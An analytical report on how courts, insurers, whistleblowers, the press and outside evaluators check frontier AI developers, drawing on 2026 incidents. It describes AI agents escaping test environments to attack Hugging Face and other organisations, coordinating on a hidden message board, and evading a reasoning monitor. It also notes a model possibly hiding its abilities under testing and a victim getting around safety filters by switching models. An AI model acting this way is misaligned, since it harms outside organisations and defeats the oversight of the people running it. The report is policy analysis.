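Courts are usually slow. The petition to coordinate the San Francisco cases dates from November 2025. The judge who granted it in February put all twelve cases on hold until another judge took over, and that judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). An emergency order can be much faster. The stalking victim obtained hers the week after she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But OpenAI had already suspended the account, and blocking one user is a far smaller request than halting the training of a model.

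### How separate are the lawsuits from each other?

American courts could in principle provide many separate checks on one developer, but lawyers often have good reasons to combine cases. The San Francisco petition argued that coordination would save work and avoid inconsistent rulings. Inconsistent rulings are unfair to the parties, but they also reveal one judge's mistakes. With all twelve cases before the same judge, one bad ruling on what counts as a defect could defeat every claim that depends on it.

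The courts in the Soelberg litigation stayed more separate. A man killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, and their estates sued in different courts. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the case over the son's death because of the state case over his mother's. The judge refused in April, reasoning that encouraging someone to harm another person and encouraging self-harm are not necessarily the same issue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

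The eight states that sued in October are less independent than they look. They filed in eight courts under their own laws, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Suppose the shared legal argument has a 30% chance of failing everywhere, and that otherwise each court independently has a 40% chance of rejecting the claim. The chance that all eight states lose is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁸, or just over 30%. A ninth state could lower that chance noticeably only if it made a different argument.

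Texas sued OpenAI separately under its own consumer-protection law, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which relates more closely to catastrophic risk than any claim in the chatbot cases.

### When the damage is larger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* when it can't pay what a court might award. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). If such a company caused $20 trillion of damage and could turn its whole value into cash, the victims would receive about 4% of their losses. A precaution that removed a 1% chance of this disaster would be worth $200 billion to society, but would save the company at most $8.5 billion in expected payments. The company would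 expect to pay nothing for a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He calls a risk *uninsurable* if the harm could be too large for a court to make anyone pay for it. Under his proposal, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, courts would charge for the uninsurable risk by adding *punitive damages* (money beyond what compensates the victim).

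In simplified form, the punitive award would be

award = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) / chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, for an expected cost of $1 billion. If the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, a $10 billion award after the near miss would give the developer the same expected cost, and so a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the danger. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might count as such a near miss, if a court accepted that a more capable system could have done something far worse in the same way.

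In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil explains that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He would apply *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite, to which courts already apply strict liability.

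### Objections to Weil's proposal

The US Constitution may not allow awards of this size. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the ordinary damages. If the near miss did $50 million of damage, the award in the example would be 200 times as large. Congress or a state could write the scheme into a statute, but the scheme would then lose the advantage of not needing a new law, and the constitutional limit would still apply.

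Developers might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If a cheap patch reduced the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% and courts still awarded $10 billion, the developer's expected liability would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, but the risk of catastrophe would stay the same. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a potential problem. He would base the award heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This is a sensible fix, but it would require the jury to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

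Some catastrophes may come without any near miss. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks of this kind. He also accepts that courts can't sensibly make a developer pay for starting a race that makes its competitors less careful. If a new model leads three rivals to cut their testing, the model's developer can't be held liable for the harm those rivals cause.

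The proposal also depends on estimates of catastrophic risk, which would probably come from the same small group of experts and evaluators that regulators consult. If that group underestimates a danger, the regulator will approve the model and the jury will set the award too low. Punitive damages would therefore protect better against a captured regulator than against mistakes by the experts.

Three other scholars have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others. Keeping both matters more for independence than choosing between them, because a court might still penalize a developer after a regulator has cleared its model.

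### How insurance could act as a check

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to examine a client before anything goes wrong. In this examination, called *underwriting*, the insurer estimates how often the client will suffer a loss and how large it will be, then decides whether to offer cover and at what price. It can list *exclusions*, losses it will not pay for, and require an audit before it offers or renews a policy. For example, an AI company might get a lower price if outside testers confirm that its agents can't reach the internet during tests.

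A company can ignore all this by going without insurance. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore proposes making insurance compulsory, as it is in the nuclear power industry. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for any event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. They alone would be liable, which makes it clear who needs the insurance, and their liability would be capped. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil also outlined a proposal for insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

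If insurance were compulsory, a developer could not legally start a training run that no insurer would cover, even if the government's own testers saw no danger. Competition weakens this check because the insurer that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and tends to win the business, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. Trout expects compulsory insurance to reduce this problem, and also expects insurers to monitor their clients and lobby for stricter rules. Trout bases these forecasts on theory and on nuclear power, which has produced far more loss data than frontier AI.

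### What insurers have done since late 2025

So far insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered harm from AI because nothing in them excluded it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The second removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work.

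National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that Berkley went further, introducing an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use or development of AI "by any person or entity". Wording this broad may backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

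Specialist cover exists but is less common. Erin Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and that insurers are removing AI from cover faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in this account because her company hopes to supply insurers with the evidence they need to price AI risk, though the exclusions support it.

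Cyber insurance is an exception. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that AI exclusions are not yet common in cyber policies, so a victim like Hugging Face might still be able to claim. The operator of the attacking agents is in a weaker position. Its cyber policy may not cover attacks on others, and its professional liability policy will generally require a wrongful act, which is hard to identify if nobody intended the attack.

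### Why insurers avoid shared failures

Insurance works because most clients don't suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has n clients, and each has a probability p of losing $1 million in a year. If ρ is the correlation between any two clients' losses, the typical variation in the total (its standard deviation) is

$1 million × √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With 10,000 clients and p = 0.01, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so holding $130 million would cover the losses in almost any year. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about $100 million. If all the losses came from one shared cause, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same in all three cases, but few insurers could survive the last one.

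AI makes this kind of shared loss plausible. Thousands of businesses may depend on the same model, and one bad update could harm them all in a week. Insuring customers of several developers would spread the risk less than it seems to, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Insurers therefore have good reason to exclude, limit or charge heavily for coverage of the failures that would also disable several of a transition plan's safeguards. They have done this before with state-sponsored cyberattacks, which most cyber policies now exclude.

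*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats literally existential risks as obviously uninsurable on the commercial market. It mentions a proposal for the government to act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. This would restore a price on the largest risks, but the same government might then both regulate developers and set their premiums, so its capture could make both checks lenient.

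### Courts, insurers and regulators compared

| | Court | Insurer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it in motion | A lawsuit, usually after harm | An application for cover or a renewal | A legal duty, a report or an official's decision |
| How fast it acts | Days for an emergency order, years for a verdict | Weeks before a policy starts, then usually once a year | Days with emergency powers, otherwise months or years |
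| Who can capture or weaken it | Politicians who appoint judges or limit lawsuits; defendants who pay plaintiffs to settle | Clients who take their business to a more lenient insurer | The industry, or politicians who control its budget and leaders |
| What information it needs | Proof of fault or defect, and of what caused the harm | Past losses, audits and the client's own answers | Developers' reports and its own tests |
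| Which harms it can't reach | Harms with no surviving or identifiable victim, and damage beyond the defendant's assets | Excluded risks and losses that hit too many clients at once | Dangers outside its territory or legal powers |

The first and third rows give the best case for using regulators, courts and insurers together. A government that stops its regulator from acting does not automatically stop a victim's family from suing, and a lenient insurer has no power over a judge. The last row shows that courts and commercial insurers are both weak against the largest catastrophes. For those, a regulator that can stop a model before release may be the only one of the three that still works.

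A legislature can disable the courts' check with a *liability shield*, a law that protects a company from some kinds of lawsuit. For example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Plaintiffs now try to avoid it by suing over a product's design. A California judge accepted this approach in June 2026 by upholding a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, as described in Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Section 230 should protect chatbots less, since the developer's own model generates the text. But if the US Supreme Court rejected the distinction between design and content, design claims could weaken across the country at once.

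Like regulators, courts and insurers depend heavily on what the developer knows and discloses. An insurer relies on its client's answers, and discovery starts only after someone has found enough evidence to sue. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October complaints about rogue agents cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face. If a company hid a similar escape and the victim never identified the attacker, there would probably be no lawsuit or insurance claim. Plaintiffs also face time limits. Elon Musk lost his suit against OpenAI in May because the jury found that he had filed too late.

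Exclusions in insurance policies also link insurers and courts. A small company that uses AI agents without cover may be unable to pay damages if it loses a lawsuit, so its victims will struggle to find a lawyer willing to work for a share of the award. Large verdicts could in turn make insurers exclude more AI risks. Compulsory cover would break this cycle for harms that insurers can afford to cover, but a legislature would have to require it.

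## Do whistleblowers and the press catch what other checks miss?

Courts and insurers can only act on what somebody tells them. If a developer keeps quiet about a danger, an employee might report it or a journalist might find out and publish it, even if the company has misled its regulator and its insurer. In the best-known incidents of 2026, however, whistleblowers and the press did little to discover what had happened, and helped mainly by making one of the incidents public.

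### How an insider's warning reaches someone who can act

An insider's warning can prevent harm only if someone notices the danger, is willing to report it, has a safe way to do so, and reaches a person who both understands the report and has the power to act on it. If each of these five conditions were met 80% of the time, about 33% of dangers (0.8⁵) would lead to action. Removing all fear of retaliation would guarantee one condition and raise the figure to 41%.

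OpenAI staff noticed early signs of trouble before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but misjudged them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board, but the people on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Whistleblower protection could have helped only if one of these employees had disagreed and wanted to take the matter further.

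Employees can lose a lot of money by speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

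Employees may also fear for their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the firing and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, which discourages everyone still at the company from speaking up. The risk is greater in small teams, because an employer can easily guess who reported a test result that only four people saw.

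A warning can also stall after it arrives. In September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme Medicare, about a break-in by one of its agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. This warning came from the company itself and concerned a specific flaw, so an employee with a vaguer worry about an unreleased model might wait even longer to be heard.

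*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. It concludes that a reporting program works better if it pays rewards, protects whistleblowers, accepts anonymous reports, advises people before they report, and has enough staff and money. The sample contains only people who came forward, so it is weaker evidence about what would persuade those who stay silent.

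### Legal protection in late 2026

Whistleblower laws tend to protect people only if they report on an approved topic through an approved channel, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. The table compares two laws with the main federal proposal.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job includes handling critical safety risks | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
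| What they can report | A substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities and some people in the company | The company and public authorities; sometimes the press | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |
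| Reward | None | None | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January | In force for the AI Act since August | Not passed |

The federal bill has the broadest list of topics. Many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law, so a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not protect people who report those risks. The bill's phrase "substantial and specific" danger comes from a law that has long protected federal employees.

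California's standard is much harder to meet, because it relies on SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and probably cost far less than the definition's $1 billion threshold. SB 53 might therefore not have protected an OpenAI employee who had predicted exactly that attack, unless the employee also had evidence of something worse or of a breach of the law's other rules. The law also does not cover the staff of outside testing companies, who may be the first to see an agent escape.

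EU law makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employer's decision harms a whistleblower who has made a report, the employer must show that it had other reasons for the decision. California shifts the burden of proof similarly. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. However, European law would probably do little to protect an engineer fired by an American company in San Francisco.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators sponsored the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. According to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, employees could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if the department did not act. They could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Back pay may still be worth much less than any company shares an employee lost.

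SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. At the top rate, an informant would receive $300,000 from the bill's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again.

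### How five incidents came to light

All five incidents in the table happened while developers were training or testing their models.

| Incident | When it happened | Who first detected it | Who made it public | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | 3–5 days |
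| Anthropic's models broke into three organizations | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| Meta's model reached outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | Meta, by late August | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Apparently the testing company Irregular, which told Google in late July | *The Wall Street Journal*, on 18 September | About four months |
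| An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, in late September | Just over three months |

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have noticed an attack before the developer told it. Its automated monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose model was responsible.

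OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July statement that its own security team had also discovered unusual activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a company presentation to reconstruct how the two companies' investigations connected. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI began tracing a break-in on its own network, where it found stolen Hugging Face credentials. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel them on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI would therefore probably have discovered the attack without Hugging Face's disclosure, but it might have taken longer to tell the public.

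The later discoveries were less independent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began two days after OpenAI's statement. The two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, which had run the tests, and Irregular warned Google at around the same time. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. At least three of the other four discoveries therefore followed from one scare in July. Meta's may have too, since the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-written database entry, also links Meta's case to Irregular.

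Google notified federal authorities and the companies Gemini had broken into, but not the public. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after the *Journal* asked about them. Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognized that the systems were real. By then, Google was one of the last large developers that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

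No employee is known to have exposed any of the five incidents, though one may have tipped off the *Journal*. Employees can't report what nobody at the company has noticed. In the Medicare case, about eight weeks passed before OpenAI identified the break-in, another four before it emailed the agency, and roughly two more before the public heard. A whistleblower or a reporter could have shortened only the last six weeks or so. Google stayed silent for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

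### Why five cases cannot give a rate

These cases don't reveal how often each route works, because incidents that nobody discovered are missing from the table. Ecologists have a way to estimate what they have missed. They catch and mark n₁ animals, release them, catch n₂ animals later, and count the m animals in the second catch that already have a mark. The estimated population is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

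Developers and their testers could count as one search and victims as another. If Meta or its tester found Meta's case, the first search found all five incidents and the second found one of them. The estimated total is then 5 × 1 / 1 = 5, which would mean no incidents remain undiscovered. If victims had reported one more incident that developers had missed, the estimate would have doubled to ten.

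The method requires two independent searches, but here a victim's discovery helped prompt most of the developers' searches. The table also includes only selected, well-publicized cases. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### What journalists need

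A journalist who investigates an AI developer needs people willing to talk, documents to support their claims, legal protection, and an employer that can pay for months of work. The law makes it riskier to talk to a journalist than to a regulator. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists among the people who can receive a protected disclosure. EU law protects people who go public, but usually only if an earlier report led to no proper action or if the danger is urgent.

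Reporters can get documents more easily once a government is involved. In the Medicare case, ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to the agency. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover a private company's internal messages. A reporter can see those only through an insider or a lawsuit that makes them public, as the Tumbler Ridge case is doing with the shooter's chat logs.

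Reporters must also be able to protect their sources. In 1972 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not excuse journalists from testifying about their sources before a grand jury. Most states give reporters some protection, but federal protection is weaker.

Some news publishers now receive money from AI developers. News Corp, which owns the *Journal*, signed a deal in 2024 that lets OpenAI use its articles. The *Journal* has still published damaging stories about OpenAI, including one about the fired executive. But a publisher that depends on such payments has a reason to soften its coverage of the company that makes them.

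### When every outside check waits for the same information

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warnings that staff missed in May and June, so the public learned of them from OpenAI's own report. The states that sued in October also relied on the company's admissions. Australian legislators had to question an OpenAI executive about a break-in that their government had learned of from OpenAI.

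Suppose information about a hidden danger gets out 30% of the time. When it does, a court, an insurer, a legislature and a newspaper each act on it 60% of the time, independently of one another. Each therefore acts in 18% of all cases (30% × 60%). If the four were fully independent, at least one would act in about 55% of cases (1 − 0.82⁴). Because they all depend on the same information getting out, the figure is only about 29% (0.3 × (1 − 0.4⁴)).

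Adding a fifth institution of the same kind would raise this to just under 30%. Adding a second, independent way for the information to get out, also with a 30% chance of working, would raise it to about 50%. In this example, another source of information therefore helps much more than another institution that can act only once the information is out.

Legal powers can provide part of that second route. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats in Congress are promising investigations of AI companies. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents that no employee dares to leak, but investigators still need a reason to look.

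### Victims, researchers and intelligence agencies

Outsiders learn some things without help from the developer or its staff. Hugging Face itself discovered the intruder in its systems. PyPI, a public library of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after one of Anthropic's models uploaded it.

Such discoveries depend on how well the victim monitors its systems. An OpenAI executive agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email. Victims may also struggle to identify the attacker. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters, which are meant to prevent misuse, blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face got around this by switching to GLM-5.2, a model from a different supplier that anyone can download and run.

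Outside researchers can examine models that the public can use, but they have much less access to unreleased ones, such as the internal prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face. Intelligence agencies could work without a developer's permission, as they would in the six-layer treaty design in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). But an agency may keep a discovery secret from courts and reporters to protect its source.

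Developers can also improve their own detection. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. After it began monitoring training in real time, it told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is a large improvement, but outsiders still depend just as much on the company's willingness to report incidents.

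Break-ins leave traces on other people's computers. If a model hides its abilities during a test, or managers ignore an alarming result, there may be no victim to notice and nothing for satellites to detect. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whistleblowers are especially useful where outsiders lack information, though trade secrecy limits what they can reveal. In such cases, employees may be the only separate source of information, and they would have to speak before any harm had occurred. The federal bill's protection for warnings about legal but dangerous conduct therefore matters more than the size of its back-pay award.

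## What people, suppliers and funders do the checks share?

Employees can report only what they notice, so a plan also needs outsiders who examine AI models directly. Only a handful of organizations do this for the most capable models, and several of them work for competing developers. A mistake by one tester can therefore affect several companies, as it did in 2026.

### One testing company, four developers

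Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well AI models can attack them. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. (OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a separate case.)

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The developers told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access. Irregular's chief executive blames human error and time pressure for the faulty isolation controls, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and models attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent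 Incidents* acknowledges that its staff missed the match and that the exercise affected a few of its customers.

Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, but Anthropic's account suggests it was wider. Anthropic first found three incidents, each in a different exercise, and later found a fourth from January 2026. The same partner built all four test environments.

Reading records of the tests was a poor way to find the fault. Irregular puts such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen records would have had less than a 10% chance of finding an incident. Trying to open an outside website from inside each test environment would probably have revealed the fault at once.

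Anthropic had switched off its misuse classifiers to measure what the models could do. That left the isolation controls and the models' training as safeguards, and the false statement about internet access made the training less effective. Anthropic first treated the models' behavior as an understandable mistake, but later concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but it would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

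Hiring four different testing companies would not have been enough. Suppose each has a 10% chance of leaving a test open to the internet. If four developers share one supplier, there is a 10% chance that all four are exposed. With four independent suppliers, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one developer is exposed rises to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). One leak can do serious damage, so a second barrier around each test matters more than using different suppliers. If each developer added its own block on the connection, and that block failed independently 10% of the time, any one developer's risk would fall to 1%. Separate suppliers help more with judging how dangerous a model is, because a second tester may notice what the first one missed.

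The UK AI Security Institute also had a breach, but for a different reason: it deliberately gave models internet access without explaining how they could use it. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute identified 19 events outside the scope of the test, of which two involved an OpenAI model and 17 involved models from another lab. OpenAI's model reused an access token that the other lab's agent had left publicly accessible, so one model's failure contributed to another's.

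### Evaluators with several clients

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, that the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) had tested its models. METR has also tested Anthropic's models, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It will run two assessments inside OpenAI. A blind spot in METR's methods could therefore affect the checks on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

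Developers control access to their unreleased models, though METR has tested two public models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

Other evaluators do take money. Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarized OpenAI's terms for outside testers, reports that OpenAI offers them funding or cheaper computing and never ties payment to the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor OpenAI, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

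Investments also link some evaluators to AI developers. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI. Anthropic took part in a 2025 funding round for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models and is now assessing OpenAI.

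People move between these organizations too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and the UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak of the UK institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research led a paper on monitoring AI reasoning, and both later joined OpenAI.

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third employee in the weeks after it promised to give outside evaluators access. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators depend on conversations with employees to learn where to look.

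When many evaluators share a background, some mistakes are more likely to recur, though the shared background does not prove bias. People who trained together may share assumptions about which dangers are realistic. Evaluators who used to work for the company they assess may also own shares in it or hope to return.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced the first four organizations.

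| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Limit or tie that could weaken the check |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models work covertly against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to, and the two have done joint research |
| METR | Two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR itself proposed |
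| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behavior | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behavior | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

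Some of the terms do protect the assessors. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's rules on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information was missing.

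Anthropic's agreement with METR gives wider access. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. But Anthropic chose METR, and METR can stay beyond the first term of eight weeks only if Anthropic agrees.

Outsiders can check only what they have time for. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Such agents can also make the same errors as the models they examine.

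### Who would choose the checker under new rules?

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and its wording leaves the choice to the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its new assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. CNBC found that it was still unsettled who would pay evaluators and whom they would report to.

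An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, makes audits harder to cancel, but it does not make the auditor independent if the company can hire any qualified auditor and replace a strict one the following year.

AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register could reveal that an auditor works for several developers or has a record of poor work. It would be more useful if it also listed each auditor's clients, investors and recent employers.

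The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could have chosen among these bodies, so a lenient one might have attracted the most business. Certification would also have helped a developer defend itself in court. One careless certifier could therefore have weakened both safeguards, the safety check and the threat of a lawsuit.

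### Where the money comes from

Philanthropy pays for much of the safety research done outside companies, and a few very rich donors supply a large share of that money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the biggest foundation in the field. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

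A 2017 disclosure shows how closely the field's institutions can be linked. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising the foundation, and that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties was good practice, but it did not remove them. Dario and Daniela Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Christiano founded the organization from which METR grew and later led AI safety work at the US government institute.

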